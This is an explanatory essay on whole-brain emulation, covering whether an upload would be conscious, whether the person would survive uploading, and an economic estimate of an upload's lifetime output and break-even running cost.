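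Carlsmith's estimate is about the peak speed of a single H100 using its tensor cores. The detailed model needs about 14,000 times as much computing power when it updates every synapse at every step, and about 300 times as much in its event-driven version. But Carlsmith set aside limits on memory and data traffic, which are the main difficulties for an emulation. The estimate is also for software that would not have to work the way a brain does or preserve a particular person's memories.

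### Distilling an emulation into a smaller network

If the brain's work takes only 10^15 FLOP/s, distillation might greatly reduce the computing power an emulation needs. Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, to give the same outputs as a larger one, the teacher. With an emulation as the teacher, researchers could train a student to copy the whole brain's behaviour or to replace one region at a time.

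Replacing regions would probably be easier, since the emulation records every spike entering and leaving each one. The cerebellum is an obvious candidate because it contains about 80% of the brain's neurons. A good substitute would remove a similar share of the arithmetic for neurons, but a smaller share of the memory if most synapses are elsewhere.

Copying the whole person from behaviour would be much harder, because speech and movement reveal little of what happens in the brain. The result would also be a simulation rather than an emulation. Like the language model trained on a diary, it might produce false memories in place of any that were missing from its training data.

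A student model could respond just as the person would over the next few seconds and still change differently over the next few years. To learn how the person's beliefs and habits develop, it would need examples from long runs of the teacher emulation. Simulating one year at human speed would cost about $350 million at the middle estimate, and would show only one of the ways the person might have changed. If the emulation is conscious, it would also have to live through that year to produce the training data.

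## Whether an emulation would be conscious

Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system's parts interact, not just on its outward behaviour. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth counts both a system's responses to inputs and its internal causal structure as part of its functional organisation. An emulation copies that internal structure, so under functionalism it is a better candidate for consciousness than a chatbot that has only learned to sound like the person.

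Uploading to an ordinary computer requires a stronger claim, computational functionalism, which adds that the relevant organisation is a computation any digital machine with enough memory could carry out. A person could accept functionalism and still think consciousness depends on something a digital computer can only approximate, such as continuous electric fields. Catherine Liang, a researcher interviewed by the McGovern Institute, says emulation may work if consciousness depends mainly on functional organisation.

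Chalmers argues that we shouldn't rule out silicon just because nobody knows how it could be conscious, since nobody knows how neurons can be conscious either. Without a principled difference between the two, he thinks the default should be that both can be. He then gives a positive argument for conscious silicon, based on gradual replacement.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Suppose each device reproduces exactly how the neuron it replaces responds to its inputs, and engineers do the same for any other part of the brain that matters. Every remaining neuron then receives the signals it would have received anyway. The patient talks and acts as before, and if she said she was conscious at the start, she says so throughout. By the end she has no biological neurons. Her experience must have done one of three things:

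- **Vanished suddenly.** One replacement took her from full consciousness to none. Chalmers divides that replacement into ten smaller ones and asks the question again, until everything depends on a single neuron or a piece of one. He finds it extremely unlikely that so small a part could make all the difference.
- **Faded.** Halfway through, she might see only in black and white, or hear but not see. Yet she would describe a sunset as fluently as ever and probably believe her own description. She would be conscious and functioning normally, but badly wrong about her own experience.
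- **Stayed.** Chalmers thinks this is by far the most plausible option, and infers that a full upload would be conscious too.

A related argument, "dancing qualia", is meant to show that the upload's experiences would also be of the same kind as the original's. In this thought experiment, control switches back and forth between a brain and its duplicate. If their experiences differed, the person's experience would change at every switch without the person noticing.

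The gradual replacement argument is often presented as a simple induction, in which replacing one neuron makes no difference to consciousness, so replacing all 86 billion makes none either. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets out this version to criticize it. The induction is weak because negligible changes can add up, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. Chalmers's version relies instead on how odd it would be to lose most of one's experience without noticing.

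The philosopher Ned Block replies that Chalmers's argument begs the question. If experience depends on neurons, replacing them would change it, and the person might not notice the change. Psychologists have shown that people can miss large changes in what they see. But those people can usually spot the change once someone points it out, whereas Chalmers's patient would go on denying her loss however carefully anyone questioned her. So fading is possible, but it would be a much stranger failure than ordinary inattention.

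A more serious objection is that the devices may be impossible. Seth reviews the arguments of the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, who think that what a neuron does depends too much on its biology for silicon to copy. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by passing straight through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some spikes may help protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, which would tie its firing to its metabolism. Pober and Schwitzgebel find these arguments convincing in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, even though they believe that consciousness can exist in very different materials.

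This is a good objection to putting chips in a skull, but it is weaker against emulation because, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggested, an emulation's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) makes the related point that if consciousness depends on more than spikes, this may only limit which algorithms could be conscious. An emulation could model nitric oxide as a concentration that rises and falls across a region, though this would take more computing power. If the biology matters in such fine detail that no feasible model can capture it, the emulation will probably not behave like the person either.

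### From artificial neurons to a program

At the end of a gradual replacement, the patient's head might contain 86 billion tiny devices, each physically acting on its neighbours. An emulation running on 20,000 GPUs has no such devices. Each chip stores millions of neurons as numbers and updates them in batches. To get from one to the other, engineers would have to:

1. move the devices' work to an outside computer, connected to the brain by radio;
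2. let each processor do the work of many devices;
3. replace the body and its surroundings with simulated ones;
4. run the whole system at whatever speed the hardware allows.

Chalmers explicitly allows the first step, and his argument seems to cover the second as well, since any remaining neurons would receive the same signals and the patient would report no change. But the second step raises a problem that Seth attributes to the philosopher Derek Shiller. Unless functionalists limit what counts as a part, a bucket of water, divided up in the right way, could briefly have the functional organisation of a brain. One of Shiller's limits is that parts must play their roles through their own causal powers. An artificial neuron does that, but a number in memory arguably doesn't, because the processor produces the effects. A functionalist can answer that changing the number changes what the other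 simulated neurons do next, and that a part needs no other causal power.

Replacement cannot test the fourth step, because the devices have to keep pace with living neurons for as long as any remain. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes Seth's observation that in a computation "only sequence matters", so a million years could pass between two steps without changing the algorithm. A brain cannot pause like that between steps. The human-scale simulation by Lu and colleagues took more than a minute to compute each simulated second. A computational functionalist has to accept that an emulation running at that speed could be conscious, and that each simulated second would feel like a second to it.

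The strength of the gradual replacement argument also depends on how much is replaced at once. Chalmers allows engineers to replace whole brain areas. In the extreme case, they could replace the entire brain with one device that produced the right speech and movements, and the patient's reports would not change. Few functionalists would conclude that the device's inner workings are irrelevant to whether it is conscious. The argument therefore supports consciousness in a neuron-by-neuron emulation much better than in a network distilled from one.

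### Simulated rain and simulated minds

The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a process does not produce it. A computer that simulates digestion, for example, does not digest anything. He held that consciousness is a higher-level property of the brain's biology, whereas a program only manipulates symbols according to rules. Seth describes another argument in this tradition, which holds that the symbols mean something only to an observer who interprets them. On this argument, if consciousness were a program, whether someone was conscious would depend on the observer.

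Chalmers replies that some properties survive simulation and others don't. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet because wetness depends on water, but a simulated computer is still a computer. A comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* gives the example of a simulated calculator, which really does add. The rainstorm therefore illustrates Searle's conclusion without supporting it, since the dispute is over whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition. As for meaning, the internal states of an emulation with cameras and a robot body would be connected to the world much as the person's were, whether or not anyone interpreted them.

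Some functionalists add that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person. Seth rightly objects that this assumes simulated people can feel.

### Integrated information theory

Koch and Tononi's doubts about emulation come from integrated information theory (IIT). The theory describes how the state of each group of elements in a physical system constrains what came before and what comes next, and how much of that constraint would disappear if the elements acted separately. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), IIT identifies the quality of an experience with this entire structure of causes and effects.

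Under integrated information theory (IIT), the relevant elements in a computer are the transistors, not the neurons they simulate. A chip has the same wiring whether it runs an emulation or a spreadsheet, and that wiring is nothing like a brain's. But IIT does not require biology. A machine with a physical circuit for every neuron, connected as the neurons are, could be conscious even though the same model running on GPUs would not be. BrainScaleS has roughly this design, on a tiny scale.

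The usual reply is the unfolding argument, from Doerig and colleagues. According to IIT, consciousness requires feedback loops, but for any network with loops, engineers could in principle build a loop-free network with the same outputs. Under IIT, only the network with loops would be conscious, so no experiment that relies on outward responses could show that the loops matter. Defenders of IIT answer that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, which the loop-free network would not have.

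*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) extends this argument to functionalist theories, because two programs can also produce the same outputs in different ways. An emulation and a network distilled from it could be such a pair. Anyone who thinks the emulation is conscious and the distilled network is not faces the same difficulty as IIT.

### Whether consciousness requires life

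Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He starts with predictive processing, the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about what causes its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the body and help regulate it, which may explain why emotions feel good or bad. Regulation also continues inside each neuron, because a living cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and maintains the boundary around them, a process biologists call autopoiesis. He concludes that what a brain does cannot be cleanly separated from what it is.

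Even sympathetic readers dispute parts of Seth's view. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks predictive processing is probably "a wrong turn". Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

The Splintered Mind's *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (2026) describes a hypothetical solar-powered robot that monitors itself for defects and orders snap-together replacement parts. Seth answers that the robot relies on ready-made components, and that a robot able to make its own from raw materials would be much closer to life. But people also need ready-made vitamins and amino acids, so the difference seems to be one of degree. The post also raises the question of why consciousness should need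 autopoiesis (self-production) at all, and neither Seth nor the other commentators give a rigorous answer.

Seth considers a weaker form of the view that consciousness depends on biology, in which it needs features such as precise timing or electric fields. Special hardware might reproduce these. In a stronger form, consciousness needs the living material itself, so an emulation on GPUs could simulate metabolism molecule by molecule without being conscious.

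Seth, Block and Tononi argued in *Nature* in 2026 that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be conscious however intelligent it becomes. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that they define intelligence so broadly that any ability scientists could measure counts as intelligence rather than as evidence of consciousness. He also finds it arbitrary to suppose consciousness might depend on biology while planning and imagination do not. This objection applies especially to an accurate emulation, which would plan, imagine and monitor its own thoughts without a metabolism. Seth can reply that planning is something a system does, so a good enough simulation of planning is planning, but that consciousness is not primarily about doing. Functionalists reject this distinction between planning and consciousness.

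### Copying and resetting

In *AIs are not people* (2026), Taylor Belrose, a former AI interpretability researcher, argues that no software can be conscious, because programs can be copied, reset and repeated endlessly, while an organism accumulates and forgets experiences irreversibly. The same argument applies to an upload on a digital computer.

Belrose's argument has the awkward consequence that whether an emulation is conscious could depend on whether it has a backup. If two emulations went through exactly the same day, one with a backup and one without, it is hard to see how the unused backup could affect what either of them feels. Similarly, people would not stop being conscious if someone invented a perfect scanner and copier for living brains. Belrose could reply that the real problem is control by an abstract program, and that copying is only a symptom of it. But then the argument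 needs a separate reason why a program cannot be conscious, which leads back to Searle's dispute with the functionalists.

Belrose also warns that if people treat AIs as conscious, AIs may outnumber and replace humanity. That may be a reason to be cautious about giving them rights, but it isn't evidence about whether they are conscious.

The emphasis on learning is a bigger problem for a frozen emulation. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* also makes continual learning a requirement for consciousness, and a frozen emulation would not meet it. The amnesic patient H.M. was plainly conscious, but he could still learn some things, so his case does not show that a brain with no lasting plasticity would be conscious.

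### The Copernican argument

In June 2026 the University of California, Riverside publicised a new argument that consciousness does not depend on flesh and blood, in Sanford's *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says*. The paper is the one by Pober and Schwitzgebel, and the argument has three premises:

1. At least a thousand species with complex goals, communication and cooperation have existed or will exist in the observable universe. That requires only one per billion galaxies.
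2. These species differ substantially in their chemistry. Life in sulphuric acid, for instance, might use silicon in places where life on Earth uses other elements.
3. Some of the species with different chemistry are conscious. Otherwise humans would be suspiciously lucky to have the one kind of chemistry that works.

The third premise extends the Copernican principle in astronomy, which holds that Earth has no privileged position. Pober and Schwitzgebel suppose that at least 20% of the species, or 200, are conscious, and think it unlikely that all 200 share Earth's chemistry.

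The argument is plausible, but it gives little support to the claim that an upload would be conscious. Seth could accept its conclusion, because the aliens it describes are alive and he already allows that life need not be carbon-based. Pober and Schwitzgebel also grant that humanlike consciousness, which an upload is supposed to have, may require something very like human neurons. Pober would assume that current chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel would leave the possibility open.

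### What evidence could help

An accurate emulation would say that it was conscious whether or not it was. Because its behaviour would be about equally likely either way, even a perfect behavioural match would barely change the odds that it was conscious.

*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* identifies one kind of biological view on which consciousness requires some functional or behavioural sophistication that computers cannot achieve. An emulation that behaved just like a person would be strong evidence against that kind of view, though not against Seth's stronger view or IIT.

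An emulation's reports of its feelings would also be better evidence of consciousness than a chatbot's. A chatbot learns from human writing, which is enough to explain why it talks about feelings. An emulation would talk about them because it copies the process that made the original person talk about them. If a computer can copy whatever part consciousness played in that process, the emulation's reports would depend on consciousness in the same way.

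Experiments on people and animals could help more. For example, researchers could test whether brains have the scale separation that emulation assumes, using methods that Seth says were developed recently. If the fine details turned out to affect large-scale activity, the case for separating the mind from its material would weaken.

Anaesthetics offer another test. The biochemist Nick Lane proposes that they work by disrupting the processes by which mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, generate electromagnetic fields. Confirming this would support the biological view, though a functionalist could still ask whether the fields matter only because they affect how neurons fire.

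Koch describes in Scientific American a test of two theories of consciousness, IIT and global workspace theory, which links consciousness to sharing information widely across the brain. An accurate emulation would share information in the same way, so results favoring the workspace theory would have supported the idea that uploads could be conscious. The evidence conflicted, and in 2023 Koch lost a bet with Chalmers that scientists would have found the neural basis of consciousness by then. Caitlin Lienkaemper told the McGovern Institute that no theory is yet complete enough to justify trusting a measure of consciousness, and that a measure valid for human brains might not work on machines.

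The most persuasive evidence would probably come from partial replacements. Suppose surgeons replaced part of a patient's visual cortex with an implant. If she could catch a ball but insisted she saw nothing, the implant would have restored some of the function of vision without the experience of seeing, and engineers would have reason to doubt that copying more of the function would restore the experience. If she said everything looked normal, Block could still say she was mistaken, but Chalmers expects most people would believe her, especially if she were a friend or relative.

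## Whether the person would survive uploading

Even a conscious upload might be a new person who merely remembers the old one's life. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule, with the same organisation and the same kind of experiences. If someone kills Chalmers, the twin's survival does not save him. Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity (being exactly alike) from numerical identity (being one and the same thing). A perfect copy of a brain's organisation guarantees only qualitative identity, so the arguments that an upload would be conscious do not show that the original person would survive.

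### A copy beside the original

Suppose a scanner reads Dave's brain without harming it, and a computer starts running the copy. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave, and that DigiDave is a copy with some rights of its own but no claim to Dave's possessions or friends. Chalmers builds an argument against destructive uploading on this reaction:

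1. If the original brain stays intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, DigiDave is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain either.
3. So Dave does not survive a destructive scan.

The second premise is plausible because everything inside the computer could be the same in both cases. It would be odd if destroying a brain in another room turned DigiDave into Dave.

DigiDave and BioDave can't both be Dave, because they would then be the same person, yet one can die while the other lives on. Someone who rejects the first premise and says that DigiDave is Dave must therefore deny that BioDave is, though BioDave has at least as good a claim. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre compares this with the roughly one in 200 early embryos that split into identical twins. Neither twin is numerically identical to the embryo, and there is no clear answer to whether the embryo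 survives.

The destructive case is the one that matters in practice, because any scan detailed enough for uploading would require a dead brain. BioDave would then be dead and unable to contradict DigiDave, but the argument implies that this makes no difference.

### Replacing the brain bit by bit

Gradual replacement, by contrast, suggests that the person would survive. Suppose engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After one month he is surely still Dave, and he seems to remain the same person from each month to the next. Identity is transitive (if a = b and b = c, then a = c), so the wholly artificial Dave of month 100 is still Dave. Anyone who disagrees has to say in which month he died. Chalmers can then shrink the steps, as he does in his argument about consciousness, until they have to say that replacing a single neuron killed him.

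This argument has the same form as the one about a man who goes bald one hair at a time, and a critic can say that Dave dies gradually. Chalmers replies that the brain's matter is naturally replaced over the years, so by that reasoning everyone may be slowly dying. His other argument relies less on the chain of small steps. If Dave stays awake throughout, he has one unbroken stream of consciousness, which Chalmers considers an extremely strong reason to think the same person continues. That argument assumes that Dave's experience would not fade during the process.

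If a person can survive having their brain gradually replaced over 100 months, it is hard to see why they would not survive the same process over 100 hours or 100 minutes. Once the process takes only seconds, each step replaces so much of the brain that continuity of consciousness becomes less certain. Replacing the whole brain at once is destructive uploading. Destructive uploading therefore looks like survival to someone who reasons from gradual replacement, but like death to someone who reasons from the case where uploading leaves the original brain intact, and these conclusions can't both be right.

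Chalmers thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. In the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, a ship whose owners replace its planks over many years still seems to be the same ship, whereas a duplicate built from scratch does not. Similarly, each new part of Dave's brain works alongside old parts before those are removed. But this reply leaves open how long the old and new parts must overlap, and a patient would need to know that to judge whether a ten-second procedure is closer to the ten-year one or to the instant one.

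Chalmers leans towards thinking that a destructive upload would be him, but he would hesitate to undergo it. He is reasonably confident that he would survive only if the replacement were gradual, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not expect that method to come first.

### Rebuilding a person from records

Chalmers also considers reconstructing someone from what they left behind, such as medical scans, genetic material, videos, letters and other people's memories. If a future AI rebuilt Einstein this way, an optimist could say Einstein had woken from a long coma, while a pessimist would say the AI had made a copy.

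Chalmers thinks reconstructing a person from records differs from ordinary uploading mainly in the delay, at least when the records are detailed brain scans. Letters, diaries and videos don't contain enough information to determine a single brain, so an AI working from them could build several Einsteins who all fit the evidence but remember different childhoods. A well-preserved brain would narrow the possibilities far more.

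### What the main theories imply

Philosophers' answers depend largely on what they think makes someone the same person over time.

| Theory | What survival requires | If the scan destroys the brain | If the original lives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The same living brain or body | The person dies | Only the original is the person |
| Psychological | The right causal links between earlier and later memories and other mental states | The person probably survives | Both have a claim, but they can't both be the person |
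| Closest continuer | Being the most closely related successor | The upload is the person | Only the original is the person |
| Parfit's view | Identity is not what matters; a suitable connection is | What matters continues | What matters continues twice |

The psychological theory goes back to John Locke. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Psychological continuity, spectrum arguments, & the possibility of uploading*, Locke thought that psychological connections make a child and an elderly adult stages of one person. The theory supports the idea that a person could survive uploading, but it has a problem when there are two copies.

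The closest-continuer theory solves that problem, but it makes a person's survival depend on facts about someone else. Suppose DigiDave wakes up believing he is Dave, and the hospital then finds that the machine failed to destroy the original. DigiDave would turn out not to be Dave, although nothing about DigiDave had changed.

Derek Parfit's view avoids this. He discussed a case in which surgeons put the two halves of a brain into different bodies and both keep working. Neither resulting person is identical to the original, but Parfit argued that the original's relation to each of them contains what matters in survival. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best way to handle copies. It leaves practical questions open, such as which of two survivors owns Dave's house. It may also disappoint a patient who wants to know which of the two she will wake up as, because Parfit holds that there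 is no further fact for her to discover.

In 2009 a survey of 931 professional philosophers found that 34% favoured a psychological view and 17% a biological one. Another 12% favoured a "further-fact" view, on which identity is something over and above physical and psychological continuity. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. Overall, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards death, and the answers followed the theories:

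| View of identity | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact | 33% | 47% |

The organisers surveyed a broader group in 2020 and also asked about uploading. Of roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered, 54% said that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death and 27% said survival. The figures for the teletransporter that year were 40% and 35%. Doubts about whether a computer can be conscious probably explain some of the gap, because the organisers did not tell people to assume that it can. The share who would call a conscious upload a different person is therefore probably lower than 54%.

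In *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026) found that 22% of 2,657 neuroscientists agreed that their field will achieve the transfer of a human's mental activity to a synthetic device. Only about 1.4% of the people invited responded, and respondents could agree with this without believing that the person would survive the transfer.

### Hayworth's case against "bad philosophy"

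In *Killed by bad philosophy*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth (2010) tells the story of a man with a bulging artery deep in his brain. To reach it, surgeons would have to cool his brain enough to stop its electrical activity for an hour. The man decides that nobody could survive that, although real patients do. He refuses the operation, and the artery bursts and kills him. His son comes to think that a philosophical mistake killed him, and Hayworth expects future generations to think the same of people who reject brain preservation.

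Hayworth argues that people mistakenly identify with their momentary experience, which he calls the "POVself", rather than with the memories, skills and habits stored in the brain's wiring, the "MEMself". Momentary experience is not very distinctive. His happiness feels more like his friend John's happiness than like his own sadness. People can also lose much of their experience without noticing, as when some stroke patients lose awareness of the whole left side of the world. People feel that everything they are is present at each moment only because they can call up any memory quickly. In his view, the wiring makes each person unique, and a computer could copy it.

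Hayworth also imagines a machine that makes a perfect copy of John, resulting in two men, John A and John B. Before the copying, a researcher asks John which of the two to jab with a pin later, and John says it makes no difference. Afterwards, when the researcher tells John A that he will be jabbed, John A is afraid and John B is relieved. Hayworth thinks their reactions expose an illogical instinct, since both men are equally continuous with the John who said it didn't matter.

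But John A's fear seems reasonable, because once both men are awake, only he will feel the pin. The symmetry holds before the copying, when neither future man has a better claim to be John, and that fits Parfit's view. It doesn't follow that after the copying either man should be indifferent to his own death because the other exists.

The surgery story has a similar limit. It shows that people can survive a complete halt in brain activity, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks survival requires an uninterrupted stream of consciousness. But the patient wakes up with the same living brain, so a biological theorist can accept the story and still reject uploading.

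Hayworth himself says that science supplies facts and that each person must decide what to count as the "true self". If so, someone who identifies with a living brain has chosen differently from him but hasn't made a scientific error. Hayworth says he feels as protective of his future uploaded self as of his future physical self. In Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. These respondents are hardly typical, but their answers suggest that not everyone shares the instinct Hayworth criticises.

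### Agar's wager

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that someone who is unsure whether they would survive uploading should decline if they have other ways to live. He calls the argument "Searle's Wager", after John Searle's view that computers can't think, and models it on Pascal's argument for believing in God. If the futurist Ray Kurzweil is right, the upload is conscious and is you, but if Searle is right, you have killed yourself. Agar thinks that even for someone who is 80% confident in Kurzweil, a 20% chance of death is too much.

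Whether it is too much depends on the payoffs, which Agar doesn't put into numbers. Suppose that death is worth 0, a long biological life 100 and life as an upload 110:

| Choice | Upload is you (80%) | Upload is not you (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Upload | 110 | 0 | 88 |

In general, uploading is the better bet if p × U > B, where p is the chance of surviving as the upload, U is the value of life as an upload and B is the value of the biological life given up. Doubts about identity and consciousness both lower p. If p is 80%, uploading is the better bet when U is more than 1.25 times B.

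So Agar also has to show that U is not much larger than B. He compares the choice to one between two lotteries. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average winnings are equal, because the first million satisfies most of their desires. Likewise, if medicine already keeps people young and healthy, they might have little use for a vastly greater intellect. They might even fear it if it could make them stop caring about their children.

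This is reasonable if such medicine arrives before uploading, as Agar expects. If it doesn't, someone with 40 years left who could expect 400 years as an upload should accept at any p above 10%, assuming each year counts equally.

Levy (2011) objects that people can't follow a rule against every action that might kill them, because too many ordinary actions would break it. This objection works against Agar's claim that uploading is irrational for anyone who isn't certain, but it is weaker against the 80/20 version, since few ordinary actions carry a one-in-five risk of death. Levy also thinks the risk is lower than Agar recognises, but he remains agnostic about whether uploading would be rational, according to the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

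A simpler reason for a healthy person to decline is that she can wait. With the values above, uploading now is worth 88, but living out her biological life and uploading at the end is worth 100 + 88 = 188. Waiting is a mistake only if something such as an accident or dementia is likely to ruin her brain first, or if the offer won't last.

The conclusion reverses for someone about to die. Gäb's *Should You Upload Your Mind?* describes a patient who is offered uploading on the last day of life. If that day is worth 1, uploading is the better bet at any p above 1/110, or about 0.9%. Even a committed pessimist might put p that high. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for some people with terminal cancer. If technicians scan the brain only after a death that would have happened anyway, B is zero, and the main downsides are the fee and any distress to the family.

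A non-destructive scan would remove the risk of death, but Agar advises against that too. He doubts that ordinary humans could keep a stable social compact with uploads whose powers kept growing. On a biological or closest-continuer theory, the person scanned would also gain no extra life from the copy.

### When the copy is imperfect

The discussion so far has assumed a perfect copy, but a real upload would have errors. On a biological theory, these errors don't affect whether the person survives, since even a perfect upload would be someone else. On a psychological theory, they matter a great deal, because memories and character can carry over in part.

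Hayworth discusses Clive Wearing, whose brain damage destroyed his memories of past events and left him unable to form new ones, though he could still play the piano and make small talk. Few would say that Wearing had died, but he had lost much of what Hayworth calls the MEMself. An upload that kept someone's skills and temperament but lost most of her memories would be in a similar position, but it would lack the living body that makes it easy to say she is still there.

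One can imagine a series of uploads of one person, each slightly less accurate than the last, from a perfect copy to a stranger. No single error turns her into someone else, so it is more natural to say that she survives to a large degree in the first few and hardly at all in the last, which is close to Parfit's view.

Nobody knows where a real upload would fall in that series. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists how likely it was that a well-preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but few respondents chose a figure near it, because the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Recovering some memories would also fall well short of recovering a person.

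Errors also complicate the wager, because U is no longer a single number. An upload with half the person's memories might be worth half as much to her, which would double the chance of success she needs before accepting. A damaged upload might also have a life worse than death. Suppose a dying patient has a 10% chance of a good life worth 110, a 20% chance of a miserable one worth −60, and a 70% chance of nothing. The expected value is 11 − 12 = −1, so she should decline even if uploading wouldn't shorten her life, unless she can trust someone to switch off a suffering upload that asks to stop.

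## Estimating an upload's value from lifetime output

Agar's wager depends on what life as an upload would be worth to the person living it. An employer or investor would instead care how much the upload could produce and what it would cost to run. For their purposes, the upload only has to behave like the original.

One way to estimate an upload's value is by lifetime-weighted output, the sum of a mind's yearly output over the years it is likely to work.

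### The formula

Each year's net output is the value of the upload's work minus the cost of running it. The formula multiplies this by speed and the number of copies, reduces it to allow for the risk that the upload has stopped working and for the wait before the money arrives, and then adds up the years:

V = Σ [n × s × H × (w − c/s) × p(t) / (1 + r)^t] − F, summed from t = 1 to T

- **V** is the net value today.
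- **n** is the number of copies.
- **s** is their speed, where 1 is human speed.
- **H** is the number of hours each copy works in a year, by an ordinary clock.
- **w** is the value of one hour of work, as the upload experiences an hour.
- **c** is the cost of running one copy for an hour by the clock, so c/s is the cost of an hour of work.
- **p(t)** is the chance that the upload is still working in year t.
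- **r** is the yearly discount rate. At 3%, $100 due in 40 years is worth about $31 today.
- **T** is the number of working years.
- **F** is the one-off cost of scanning the brain and building the model.

If a destructive scan cuts short a career, V should also fall by whatever the original would have gone on to earn.

No published work appears to estimate an upload's dollar value from lifetime output. Sandberg and Bostrom say in the abstract of their roadmap that copyable brains could have a substantial economic impact, but give no figure there. Hanson asks only whether a copy's wages would cover a minimum standard of living and loan repayments on its hardware. Schons estimates the cost of building the first human emulation, but expects the benefits to come from research, such as trying some experiments on a computer before doing them in living tissue.

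The closest established method is the one economists use to value human workers. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024) defines a country's human capital as the present value of the earnings its current workforce can expect. The estimates come from surveys of pay by age, sex and education. They account for deaths, assume that people work for at most 50 years, from 15 to 65, and use a discount rate of 4%. They also assume no wage growth, so a 30-year-old man is expected to earn at 50 what 50-year-old men with the same education earn now.

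On this measure, human capital makes up about 60% of the world's wealth, with $331,418 per person in high-income OECD countries and $5,215 in low-income countries. The World Bank does not deduct the cost of keeping a worker alive, but some versions of the method do. Those versions are closer to the formula for an upload, which deducts the cost of hardware and electricity instead of food and rent.

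### A worked example

If a worker's time is worth $200 an hour, roughly what a senior professional costs, and she works 2,000 hours a year, she produces $400,000 a year, or $16 million over 40 years. Discounted at 3%, that output is worth about $9.2 million today. The wage, hours and discount rate are illustrative assumptions, and the estimate leaves out, for now, the cost of scanning her and running the upload.

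If she could work forever, the undiscounted total would be infinite, but the discounted total would be only $400,000 / 0.03, or $13.3 million. Her output after year 40 would account for about $4.1 million of this, less than half of what a second copy would add in its first 40 years.

| Case | Value today at 3% |
|---|---|
| One copy, 40 years | $9.2 million |
| One copy, for ever | $13.3 million |
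| One copy, for ever, but with a 1% risk of loss each year | $9.9 million |
| Two copies, 40 years | $18.5 million |
| One copy at five times human speed, 40 years | $46.2 million |
| One copy at five times human speed that wears out after 40 years of experience | $14.0 million |

Copying and speed therefore matter more than immortality, at least for output. On the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky reaches the same conclusion without a calculation. He calls digital immortality "small potatoes" compared with the productivity that copying and speed would bring.

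In the last row of the table, an upload running five times as fast gets through 40 years of experience in eight calendar years. If its mind then wears out, it has done no more work than the original would have, only sooner. Hanson suggests that uploads might go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. At human speed, a limit of 300 years would hardly change V, because discounting removes nearly all the value of later years. A much faster upload would reach the limit while its work was still valuable, and its owner would have to go back to an earlier saved copy.

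How much immortality adds to an upload's value also depends on the discount rate. At 1%, a 40-year career is worth $13.1 million and an endless one is worth about three times as much, $40 million. The results are similar at 3% if wages grow by 2% a year. The World Bank's assumption of no wage growth therefore has a much larger effect on the value of an endless career than on that of a human one, where the effect is modest. But wages could also fall, since cheap copying would increase the supply of workers.

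T also doesn't have to equal the length of a human career, because an employer could copy an experienced worker and skip the training. In *The Age of Em*, his book on a society of emulations, or ems, Hanson expects most ems to be near their peak productivity, at a subjective age of 50 or more, and most copies to be short-lived. If copies last only an afternoon, their value depends on the total hours they work and hardly at all on how long each one lasts.

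### The break-even cost

The example so far has assumed that running an upload is free. At the middle estimate of the hardware cost, $40,000 an hour, the result for a $200-an-hour worker is a heavy loss:

| Speed | Cost per hour of work | Fall in cost needed to break even | Yearly loss per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | $40,000 | 200 times | $79.6 million |
| Three times | $13,300 | 67 times | $78.8 million |
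| Five times | $8,000 | 40 times | $78.0 million |

Costs must therefore fall by a factor of 40 to 200 before V can be positive, even if the scan is free. Until then, each copy adds to the loss. If the hardware estimate is off by a factor of two in either direction, the range widens to 20 to 400. The lower end of each range is probably optimistic because it assumes the upload runs at five times human speed.

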